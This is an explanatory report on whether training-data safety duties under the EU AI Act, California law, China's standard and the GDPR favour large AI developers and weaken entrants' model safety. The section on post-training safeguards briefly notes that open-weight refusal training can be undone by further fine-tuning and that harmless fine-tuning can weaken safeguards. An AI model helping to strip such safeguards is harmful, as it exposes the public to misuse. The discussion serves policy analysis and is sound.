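# Do Safety Rules for Training Data Favour Large AI Developers and Make Newcomers' Models Less Safe?

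## The question and the claims it rests on

A data-safety obligation is a legal duty on an AI developer to document a model's training data, source it lawfully, check it, or filter harmful material out of it. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, now contain such duties. Supporters want safer models and better protection for the people whose writing and personal details end up in training sets. Critics worry that a large developer that already leads the market (an incumbent) can spread the cost of compliance over an enormous business, while a smaller or newer competitor (an entrant) cannot, so the duty may protect incumbents from competition. They also worry that entrants that cannot afford careful data work may release less safe models. A rule meant to raise safety would then widen the safety gap, the difference in measured safety between incumbents' models and entrants'.

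Writers on AI policy often say that safety rules favour large developers, but they seldom argue for the claim. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a paper on the political economy of responsible AI, gives it half a sentence and one citation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which opposes the campaign to loosen AI rules, reports with evident doubt the claim that compliance costs kill start-ups.

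### How a model learns, and what data work changes

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During pretraining, the developer's software feeds in batches of text as tokens (words or pieces of words), compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026, the start-up Reflection AI reported pretraining its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

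Such a model learns chemistry and French grammar from its training text, without anyone programming them in, because each helps it predict some part of that text. The make-up of the data therefore matters for safety. Bengio and colleagues give the example of virology papers, which may make a model trained on them better able to assist with harmful work in biology.

Curation is what a developer does to this text before training, such as selecting sources, deleting duplicates, giving some kinds of text more weight than others, and documenting the result. Filtering is the part of curation that removes unwanted documents or passages. One method starts with a blocklist, a list of terms that flags any document containing them. Blocklists take little computation but also flag harmless documents, so a developer may add a classifier, a smaller model that reads the flagged documents and picks out the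 dangerous ones. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment on language models of 6.9 billion parameters, used both methods. Its blocklist removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a later stage of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.36 per cent, and adding a classifier cut that to 4.96 per cent, so nearly half of what the blocklist had flagged was kept. Adding a classifier therefore saves useful text, but the developer has to build and run another model.

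Bengio and colleagues consider filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but they also list problems with it. Filtering very large datasets is costly, errors occur, the quality of the data can suffer, and whether a document is harmful often depends on context. Filtering practice also varies between developers. For Beam, Reflection AI removed duplicates, explicit content and sensitive personal information, but left detection tailored to individual harms for later.

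Post-training safeguards change a model's behaviour after pretraining. The developer trains the model further on examples of good responses, then rewards it for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Reflection AI built its examples over several rounds, each time attacking the current version of Beam and adding the successful attacks to the next round's training data. In the company's own tests, Beam refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Refusal training may leave dangerous knowledge in the model, whereas filtering the pretraining data well should keep much of it out.

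That distinction matters most for open-weight models such as Beam, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues explain that malicious users can undo such a model's refusal training by training it a little further on harmful examples, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are public. Adding knowledge the model never learned is harder, which explains much of safety researchers' interest in filtering.

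### Three kinds of entrant

Many entrants never touch pretraining data, so a duty over that data reaches them unevenly.

Some entrants, such as Reflection AI, pretrain from scratch. They choose their own data sources, so every data-safety obligation falls on them directly, and they have to do the work before the model brings in any revenue. Few entrants do this, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate.

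Many more download another developer's open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset, for instance to draft legal documents or take medical notes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the hosting site Hugging Face held over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent of the original training. A fine-tuner can document and filter the data it adds, but it cannot filter pretraining data it has never seen, and it can describe that data only as well as the original developer has. The paper also cites evidence that fine-tuners can add risk of their own, because fine-tuning even on harmless, commonly used datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

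Other entrants hold no weights. They send requests to somebody else's model through a paid interface and build a product around the replies. According to Williams and colleagues, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. A duty over pretraining data affects these companies only through the price and terms set by their supplier, which may well be an incumbent. Some interfaces allow limited fine-tuning, so this group overlaps with the fine-tuners. The practical difference is that a company that holds the weights can examine and repair a model in ways that an interface does not permit.

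Which company in this supply chain bears a duty can change the duty's effect, and even reverse it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company creates a general-purpose system and a specialist then adapts it. If the regulator sets a weak safety floor for the specialist alone, the creator can cut its own spending on safety, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference, and the finished product can end up less safe than with no rule. Suitable floors for both companies prevent this.

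### Costs and concentration

Whether a duty favours large developers depends heavily on the kind of cost it creates. A fixed cost, such as building a classifier or hiring a compliance officer, stays the same however much data a developer trains on and however much it sells. A variable cost, such as running the classifier over every document, grows with the amount of data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier costs $1 million to build and $20 to run on each billion tokens. A developer training on 20 trillion tokens pays $1.4 million in all, or $70 per billion tokens. A developer training on 1 trillion pays $1.02 million, or $1,020 per billion, more than fourteen times as much. If the whole cost were variable, both would pay $20 per billion.

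Filtering is a variable cost with respect to data, but a developer pays it before training, and it does not rise with the number of customers who later use the model. If two developers have equally large datasets but very unequal sales, the one with lower sales pays more per unit of output, even if filtering has no fixed cost.

Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Two equal firms give 50² + 50² = 5,000, a monopoly gives 10,000, and many small firms give a figure near zero. In an example from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent give 2,600, well above the 1,800 at which American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated. If one of the smaller firms closed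 and the other three gained its customers in proportion to their size, the index would rise to about 3,440. But the index includes only firms in the market, so it does not directly reflect a start-up that never launched because of a new rule.

A high HHI also does not prove that regulation caused the concentration. The market for general-purpose AI was already highly concentrated at the start of 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributed this to the up-front cost of computing power, skilled labour and vast datasets. To separate a rule's effect from other changes at the time, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group the rule affects with the change over the same period in a group it does not affect. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) summarises the textbook example, Card and Krueger's 1994 study, which compared fast-food jobs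 in New Jersey, where the minimum wage rose from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, with those in Pennsylvania.

For example, if the number of start-ups fell from 100 to 80 in a regulated region and from 100 to 95 in an unregulated one, the estimated effect of the rule would be a loss of 15 start-ups. This assumes that the regulated region would have lost 5 anyway. This assumption, called parallel trends, is hard to verify, and it is especially doubtful for AI because developers sell across borders, so a rule in one region may well change what happens in the comparison region.

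### The chain of five links

The claim that data-safety obligations favour incumbents and make entrants' models less safe breaks into five parts:

1. The rules demand costly data work.
2. The burden of that work per unit of output falls as a developer grows.
3. The burden drives entrants out of the market or towards large firms' products.
4. The entrants that remain do the data work worse.
5. Worse data work makes less safe models.

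Each of these claims sounds plausible alone, which makes it easy to overrate the conclusion. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about one in three. The claims could also fail in different ways. A law may require only a short summary of sources, or may exempt small developers. The cost may be real but trivial next to a computing bill of many millions. Entrants may do the data work well using a filter somebody else has built. For some harms, filtering may matter less than refusal training.

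The complaint about competition needs only the first three links. The complaint about safety does not require any company to leave the market, and exits could weaken it. If the entrants that close are those whose data work was worst, the average safety of the remaining entrants rises. Similarly, an entrant that gives up pretraining and builds on an incumbent's well-protected model may ship a safer product than it would have made alone, even as the market becomes more concentrated. Evidence for the third link can therefore support the competition complaint while weakening the safety one.

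### Compliance or exemption

This leaves regulators with an awkward choice. If entrants must comply, competition may suffer; if they are exempt, safety may.

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, formally model a version of the trade-off. Two companies each fit a simple statistical model to data, labelling part of it for performance and part for safety, and the safety labels reduce performance somewhat. Public and regulatory scrutiny holds the incumbent to a stricter safety standard than the entrant. The entrant can then match the incumbent's performance with a finite amount of data, even if the incumbent has an unlimited supply. The entrant needs more data as the gap between the two standards narrows. With settings drawn from research on language models, halving the gap multiplies the requirement by roughly eight at first, and by roughly fifteen once the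 gap is smaller. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the gap open has a drawback, which they call "a race to the bottom for safety".

Their result applies only partly to data duties, because in their model safety reduces performance, whereas the argument about compliance is mainly about money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) deals with money directly. It models one provider that rents out an AI system to several competing firms. In this model, a mandatory minimum level of safety raises spending on safety but lowers profits, so a strict rule might drive the provider out of the market. The paper covers only everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophic risks.

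These are theories. The best-studied precedent is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the economic studies of the GDPR as the best available estimates of what such regulation costs. It considers the finding that the cost fell on small firms to be more robust than the size of any particular effect. But the GDPR regulates personal data across the whole economy, so it can inform at most the first three links. Experiments such as *Deep Ignorance* bear on the last link. Nobody appears to have published a study that measures the whole chain for AI developers, from the text of a rule to the safety of the models that entrants release.

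## What the law requires of training data, and of which developers

Whether a law requires costly data work depends on the kind of duty it creates. A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish information about its training data or give that information to regulators. A sourcing duty limits where the data may come from, usually to protect copyright or privacy. A content duty requires the developer to check the data for harmful material or remove that material.

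A developer can meet a disclosure duty without changing its training data. A sourcing duty may remove a lot of text, but the choice depends on who owns the text or whom it describes. It may exclude a newspaper's recipe archive and still allow an out-of-copyright manual on poisons. Only a content duty directly targets harmful knowledge. The EU and California have mostly written disclosure and sourcing duties, and China has probably come closest to a general content duty.

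### Duties on every general-purpose model in the EU

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are the products people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Its duties on pretraining data mainly concern "general-purpose" models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), these include OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. The Act covers anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text.

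The European Union made the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed the duties on high-risk systems but, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, did not suspend or defer those on general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current wording of those duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, supply information to companies that want to build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The article does not require providers to filter anything.

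For the summary, developers fill in a form, which the Commission issued with guidance on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and requires different amounts of detail for different sources:

- For free public datasets, the developer names and links to each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data it used in that medium (text, images and so on).
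- For data under commercial licence from rights holders, it states only that it has such licences and which media they cover.
- For pages it scraped itself, it names its crawlers, describes how they behave, gives the collection dates, and lists the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content.
- For data from its own users, it states whether it trained on them and describes the services that collected them.
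- For text that another AI model generated, it names that model if the model is on the market.

Developers need only report which of three ranges the volume of their training data falls in. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Reflection AI's Beam, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, would fall in the top range, as would a model trained on ten times as much. Developers also do not have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

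The Commission designed these differences to protect trade secrets, but they probably reveal more about entrants than about incumbents. A start-up that trains mostly on public datasets has to name nearly all of its important sources, while an incumbent with publishing deals and a billion users can describe much of its data in a few lines. The harm to the start-up is limited, though, because anyone can already download the datasets it names. The Commission also expects the summaries to help competition, for instance by showing whether a company trained its model on data from users of its own products.

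In the last part of the form, the developer describes in general terms any measures it took to avoid or remove illegal content, such as keyword lists or classifiers. The Commission calls these measures "advisable" where the data probably include illegal material, and mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. A developer that took no such measures would apparently just say so, although other laws on illegal material would still apply to it. This part does not cover legal but dangerous text, such as the virology papers that concern Bengio and colleagues.

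Models new to the EU market have needed a training-data summary since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot recover the information. A developer that keeps training a model on new data has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it materially.

### Copyright and personal data

The copyright policy governs how developers source their data. EU law lets companies copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form, and Article 53 requires developers to identify and respect those opt-outs. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) notes that lawyers still disagree about whether this exception covers AI training. It also describes a separate exception, which owners cannot opt out of, for research organisations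 and cultural institutions. A university may therefore be able to copy material for its research that a start-up could not.

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to crawl only content they can lawfully access and to obey robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, a signatory that also runs a search engine must keep search separate from AI training, so that a site can refuse training without disappearing from search results. This commitment affects Google far more than any start-up.

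Kyrychenko and colleagues doubt that regulators can check much of this. Developers document their own filtering, and the authorities investigate only after someone reports an infringement. Accurate filtering is also hard, because copyright databases are incomplete, differ between countries and cannot show whether a quotation is legitimate.

For personal data, the GDPR also requires a developer to have a legal basis for processing, to inform people if it obtained their data from somebody else, and in many cases to let them object. Italy's data protection authority enforced these rules against OpenAI in March 2023, when it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT. A month later it accepted OpenAI's remedies, which included an opt-out from training for everyone in Europe. In a decision dated November 2024, it also fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the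 company had trained on personal data without first identifying a legal basis.

Other countries' sourcing rules vary widely. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that Japan lets developers analyse copyrighted works for commercial purposes, Singapore allows this if the developer has lawful access to them, and South Korea's guidelines require permission. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a general defence to copyright claims, and courts are deciding case by case whether it covers AI training. A developer's sourcing costs may therefore depend more on where it trains and sells than on its size.

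### Models above the computing threshold

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to assess and reduce risk only if their models have "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The 2026 amendment did not change this threshold.

A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token. A dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on as many tokens as Beam was, would need 6 × 70 billion × 23.8 trillion operations, or almost exactly 10²⁵, which an ambitious entrant can reach.

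The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worry about this. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote it assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these duties. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years, and urge the Commission to raise it, add measures of capability, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. If the Commission does nothing, cheaper computing will gradually bring more entrants under rules written with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in mind.

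Signatories of this chapter write a safety framework and assess their model's systemic risks before release. If those risks are unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess the model again. In Measure 5.1, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), they commit to appropriate safety mitigations "along the entire model lifecycle". This includes development before release, and therefore training data. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, mentions filtering and cleaning training data among the Code's examples of mitigations that may be appropriate, along with changing the model's behaviour and releasing the model in stages.

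Filtering is therefore optional under the Code, and a company that can keep risk acceptable through refusal training and staged access need not do it. Some of the chapter's opening principles might still push developers towards filtering. Signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures, and that they should develop precise methods, such as ways to reduce biological risk without losing useful biomedical ability. If careful filtering became standard among leading developers, an entrant above the threshold could find it hard to justify doing less.

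The 2026 amendment describes codes of this kind as having "limited legal effect", and it removed the Commission's power to make the Code binding through an implementing act. Companies that do not sign must show compliance some other way. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models. Companies that followed such standards would be legally presumed to comply.

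### High-risk systems

Article 10 of the Act, on data governance, does regulate the quality of the data themselves, but it applies to high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as CV-sorting software, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. Providers must train, validate and test these systems on datasets that meet set quality criteria. They must also have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. These rules are meant to make a hiring tool, for example, treat applicants fairly, and have little to do with whether a model can help somebody make a weapon.

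This duty usually falls on the company that makes the finished product. A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model into a credit-scoring tool is responsible for its datasets, but the article does not specify how far that responsibility extends into the original model's pretraining data. The Act helps the start-up by requiring a written agreement between it and the model's supplier on the information and technical access it will need, even if the supplier offers the general-purpose model under an open-source licence. Where a company turns somebody else's finished system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate unless it has clearly ruled out that use, which an incumbent can do in its terms of use. The 2026 amendment made breaches of the agreement and cooperation duties punishable by fines.

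The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that act as safety components of regulated products. The EU said it postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

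Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption is one of the few parts of the Act that plainly favour early entrants. A company that starts selling a CV-sorting tool in 2027 can keep selling it without meeting Article 10, but a competitor that launches an identical tool in 2028 must comply.

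### Child sexual abuse material

The EU's newest rule in this area comes closer to a content duty. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for the purpose. It also covers any system whose design or training makes such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

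A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, lists measures a provider could take, starting with "data cleaning", then refusal training, controls on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions and systems for detecting abuse. A company that offers an image generator through its own website could use several of these without changing its training data. An open-weight developer has fewer choices, because it cannot monitor how people use the model, and users can easily undo refusal training. Data cleaning is therefore likely to matter more to entrants that publish their weights than to incumbents that do not.

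The recital partly allows for this difference. When people get round the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective action only if that is reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases as an example. The ban still applies to open-source systems. National law may allow exceptions, including for testing whether a system complies.

### China and the United States

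China's national security standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, may be the closest any country has come to a general duty to filter training data. The developer samples the training corpus, and the share of acceptable items has to reach a set pass rate. This requirement applies to the data regardless of what the finished model does, whereas EU law mostly concerns paperwork or outcomes. The standard adds to the Interim Measures of July 2023, which require providers to respect intellectual property when they train models, as Kyrychenko and colleagues explain.

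Sampling finds common problems but often misses rare ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one document in 10,000 contains detailed instructions for making a weapon. A random sample of 1,000 documents would contain none of them about nine times out of ten, and the corpus would pass a 99 per cent test even if the sample did contain one. A developer could therefore pass such a check while keeping the text that worries safety researchers most. Removing that text requires searching the whole corpus, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment.

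In the United States, the clearest duty comes from California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to the public to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The law lists 12 categories of information, according to the trade publication PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). They include the data's sources or owners, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them, and how it cleaned them. The law does not require developers to clean their data.

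OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to publish. OpenAI wrote a short narrative, while Anthropic went through the categories one by one. Both described their data in broad terms, such as publicly available information, material from third parties, user data subject to an opt-out, and synthetic data, and neither named any datasets. Both acknowledged that their data may include copyrighted works and personal information, and OpenAI added that it takes steps to reduce the personal information. PYMNTS expects other developers to copy this approach, because the law allows estimates and general descriptions and does not define how much detail is enough. A small company could probably comply at this level, since it takes only a few pages of careful drafting.

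California also considered a much heavier duty in AB 412, which would have required developers to list the copyrighted works in their training data and help rights holders make digital fingerprints of them, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each violation. EFF, a digital-rights group that campaigned against the bill, argued that a two-person start-up would face the same burden as Google or Meta, and that big companies would benefit because they can hire compliance teams. The bill exempted only some non-commercial work and developers that use only public or self-owned data, an exemption EFF considered useless in practice. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that the bill was not adopted. EFF's argument is persuasive against AB 412, but it applies much less to AB 2013, which does not require developers to identify individual works.

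### Who gets lighter duties

The AI Act treats developers differently according to their size, licence, computing power and whether they built the original model. EU law defines small and medium-sized enterprises as, broadly, firms with fewer than 250 staff. The 2026 amendment extended several of the concessions for these firms to "small mid-caps", the next size up.

| Developer | Lighter treatment | What still applies |
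|---|---|---|
| Builds a model solely for scientific research | Outside the AI Act | Other EU law, including copyright and data protection |
| Is still developing or testing before release | Outside the AI Act, except for real-world testing | The Act, once the model or system reaches the market |
| Releases a general-purpose model under an open-source licence, without systemic risk | No duty to prepare technical documentation or information for companies building on the model | Copyright policy and public summary |
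| Trains a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ operations | No automatic presumption of systemic risk | All the ordinary duties on general-purpose models |
| Is a small firm with a general-purpose model | Shorter list of scraped domains; simpler ways to follow the Code | Copyright policy and public summary; the same maximum fine as a large firm |
| Modifies another company's general-purpose model | Summary covers only the data it added, and only if the change makes it the provider of a new model | Must name the original model |
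| Is a small or mid-cap firm with a high-risk system | Simplified technical documentation; quality management in proportion to its size; lower maximum fine | Article 10 on data quality |

The concession on listing domains makes the list much shorter for a big crawl. For a crawl of 100,000 domains, a large firm must list 10,000, while a small firm must list 5 per cent or 1,000, whichever is lower, which here means 1,000. This may save the small firm little work, since a program can produce either list.

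Fine-tuners get more relief. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model on a few thousand legal documents has to describe only those documents, if it owes a summary at all. The open-source exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. An open-weight model with a more restrictive licence does not qualify, nor does any open model with systemic risk.

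The Act never gave small firms a general duty to filter training data, so the concessions don't remove one. The nearest equivalent, the mitigation duty, applies only to models with systemic risk. This weakens the complaint that EU filtering rules crush small developers, and it means the law lets most entrants decide how to handle dangerous but legal text.

### Fines and enforcement

The Act's rules on fines are harder on small model developers than its other rules are. Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Every company with a turnover below €500 million therefore faces the same €15 million ceiling. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, that is 150 per cent of a year's turnover. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the ceiling is €3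 billion, or 3 per cent.

For ordinary breaches of the high-risk rules, by contrast, a small or mid-cap firm faces whichever limit is lower. The same €10 million start-up could pay at most €300,000. The Commission can fine a model provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. It must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate, so it is unlikely to bankrupt a start-up over a badly written summary. But investors and lawyers look at maximum penalties, and Article 101 lacks the lower-limit rule that protects small firms elsewhere in the Act.

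The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and request corrective measures. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the training summary form correctly, but it will not check the training data work by work.

The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model. For these systems, it can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. An incumbent with its own model and chatbot will therefore deal mostly with one regulator, while a start-up whose product runs on that model will usually answer to national authorities, possibly in several countries.

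### How developers have complied with the EU summary

The first evidence on compliance does not suggest that disclosure is easier for large firms than for small ones. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed the five summaries they could find by March 2026. Four met the Act's standard, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI initiative, which received top marks throughout. The fifth, for Microsoft's Phi, did not. Seven months after the duty took effect, they found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although OpenAI had already published its vaguer Californian disclosure.

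Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that if small teams can do this without much difficulty, wealthy laboratories can too. That seems right, but five summaries cannot show that the duty is easy for small developers in general to meet. The developers that publish are likely to be those that find it easiest, and open-source projects like these often document their data anyway. A commercial start-up with poor records, or with something to hide from rights holders, might find the form much harder to complete. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness in AI, supported the research.

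The large developers probably stayed silent more because of incentives than cost. Until August 2026 the Commission could not penalise anyone for a missing summary, while publishing one risked copyright claims and gave competitors information. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies were exploiting this delay in enforcement. During that period, the burden fell on the smaller developers that complied in good faith, while large developers that ignored the duty avoided both the work and the risks.

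## What the GDPR did to market concentration and entry

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. The law covers anyone who processes the personal data of people in the EU, including foreign firms that target them. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the law took effect for firms of every size on the same day, economists can compare markets before and after that date to study whether it caused small firms to lose customers or investment, or to close.

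### Websites cut their suppliers and kept Google

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studies the vendors that websites use to sell advertising space, count visitors, host videos or add a Facebook button. The journal version has the same headline figures. The Marketing Science Institute, which has corporate members, and a programme at George Mason University helped fund the work.

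When someone opens a web page, the browser contacts these vendors' servers and often sends an identifier, such as a cookie, that the GDPR treats as personal data. Researchers can record that traffic to see which business buys from which, information that is normally hidden in private contracts. Johnson and colleagues took the 2,000 most visited sites in each of the 28 EU countries, the United States, Canada and the world as a whole. After they removed overlaps and sites that never loaded, 27,303 sites remained. Their software opened each home page through a connection that made it look like a visitor in France. It ran on 23 and 24 May 2018, just before the deadline, and 13 more times by early December.

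The average site used 14.5 vendors before the law applied and 12.4 a week after the deadline. Three quarters of this fall of about 15 per cent came within days. Over the same period, the vendor market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, rose 17 per cent, from 145.7 to 171.0. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices or revenue, so they based each vendor's market share on the number of sites that used it.

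Those HHI figures are low for a market that Google dominates because the index counts Google's advertising, analytics and code-hosting products as separate vendors and pools them with firms that do different jobs. Google's products together accounted for 28.8 per cent of all links between sites and vendors before the deadline and 31.9 per cent a week later. If Google counts as one company, the study's shares imply an HHI of roughly 860 before and 1,050 after, a rise of more than a fifth.

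The pattern differed between services. The table's last column covers sites that had used both the category's leading vendor and a rival, then dropped one.

| Service | Vendors per site after one week | HHI after one week | HHI after 27 weeks | How often the site kept the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24.1% | +25.3% | +6.3% | 98.9% (Google) |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +2.3% | −1.5% | 74.3% (Google) |
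| Audience measurement | −10.9% | +5.8% | −0.2% | 93.5% (Google) |
| Social media | −11.5% | +3.8% | −3.6% | 87.2% (Facebook) |

The percentages understate some of these changes. Audience measurement was already so concentrated that a 5.8 per cent rise added 239 points to its HHI, and American authorities look closely at mergers that add about 100. In "native" advertising, where ads imitate a site's own articles, the HHI instead fell by 4.8 per cent in the first week, and the leading firm usually lost out to its rivals. But this was a tiny category, with only 23 contests between the leading firm and its rivals.

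Johnson and colleagues found that the HHI rose by 19.3 per cent among vendors that probably handled personal data, compared with 5.6 per cent among the rest. When they left out Google and Facebook, concentration among the remaining vendors fell by 6.2 per cent. The benefit therefore went to those two companies and not to big vendors in general.

Consent pop-ups made no visible difference to the rise in concentration. The HHI rose by 25 points both among sites with a consent tool and among sites without one. In 2015 the economists Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker had argued that consent rules would favour large firms, because people agree more readily to a company they know. But visitors had little chance to influence the choice of vendor, since few sites showed them a list.

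### Why a customer keeps its biggest supplier

Websites chose their own vendors, and the law gave them a reason to choose large ones. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, explain that a website can share legal responsibility for what its vendors do with visitors' data, and that users can sue the site. A site that cannot check 14 vendors can lower its risk by using fewer, and it may well prefer to keep those with enough money and lawyers to survive a legal challenge. A company like Google also offers many services, and data that stays inside one company carries less legal risk than data that passes between several.

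Nobody observed the websites' reasons, though. Google's products may have been better, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. Convenience is a weaker explanation, because in 2018 Google and Facebook both stayed out of the industry's shared system for passing on users' consent choices. Sites kept them even though they had to send each a separate signal. Google offset some of this inconvenience by handling compliance for several advertising vendors through its own contracts.

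Large vendors lost customers too. In the first week, the share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3 to 72.0 per cent, and Facebook's share fell from 49.8 to 45.0 per cent. Smaller vendors lost proportionally more, but very few left the market. Vendors that had left by December had held only 1.96 per cent of the original links, and new vendors added 2.03 per cent. In this market, the law shifted market share towards large suppliers without driving many small ones out of business.

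### The rise faded within months

By early December 2018, the average site used as many vendors as it had before the deadline, and the overall HHI was within 1 per cent of its starting level. Compared with before the law, advertising, which regulators had criticised most, was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated, while social media was slightly less concentrated. Sites restored only about a third of the vendor links they had dropped, and much of the growth in vendor use came from sites adding existing vendors they had not used before.

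The GDPR's effect may have lasted despite the recovery. Vendor use had grown by about 6 per cent in the year before the deadline, so without the GDPR the average site might have reached about 15 vendors by December. Johnson and colleagues could not settle this because they had no unaffected group of sites for comparison and only one scan from before the deadline. They therefore put most weight on the first week, when other trends had little time to affect vendor use.

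The recovery may also reflect weak enforcement. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until December 2020, when CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. Johnson and colleagues examined two occasions when websites had reason to expect closer scrutiny: the industry's revised consent standard in autumn 2020 and a CNIL deadline in spring 2021. Vendor use fell and concentration rose both times. This suggests that firms turn to large suppliers when they expect a regulator to act, and become less cautious when regulators don't act.

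### A larger sample and a much smaller effect

Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, including the year before the law applied. They also found that sites cut their contacts with vendors and that Google gained market share, but their estimates are far smaller. The HHI rose by 16 points from 951, or 1.7 per cent, and Google's share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 per cent. When they excluded Google, they found no clear change in concentration. Google gained 1.4 percentage points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, but lost 1.1 in video players and 0.4 in code hosting.

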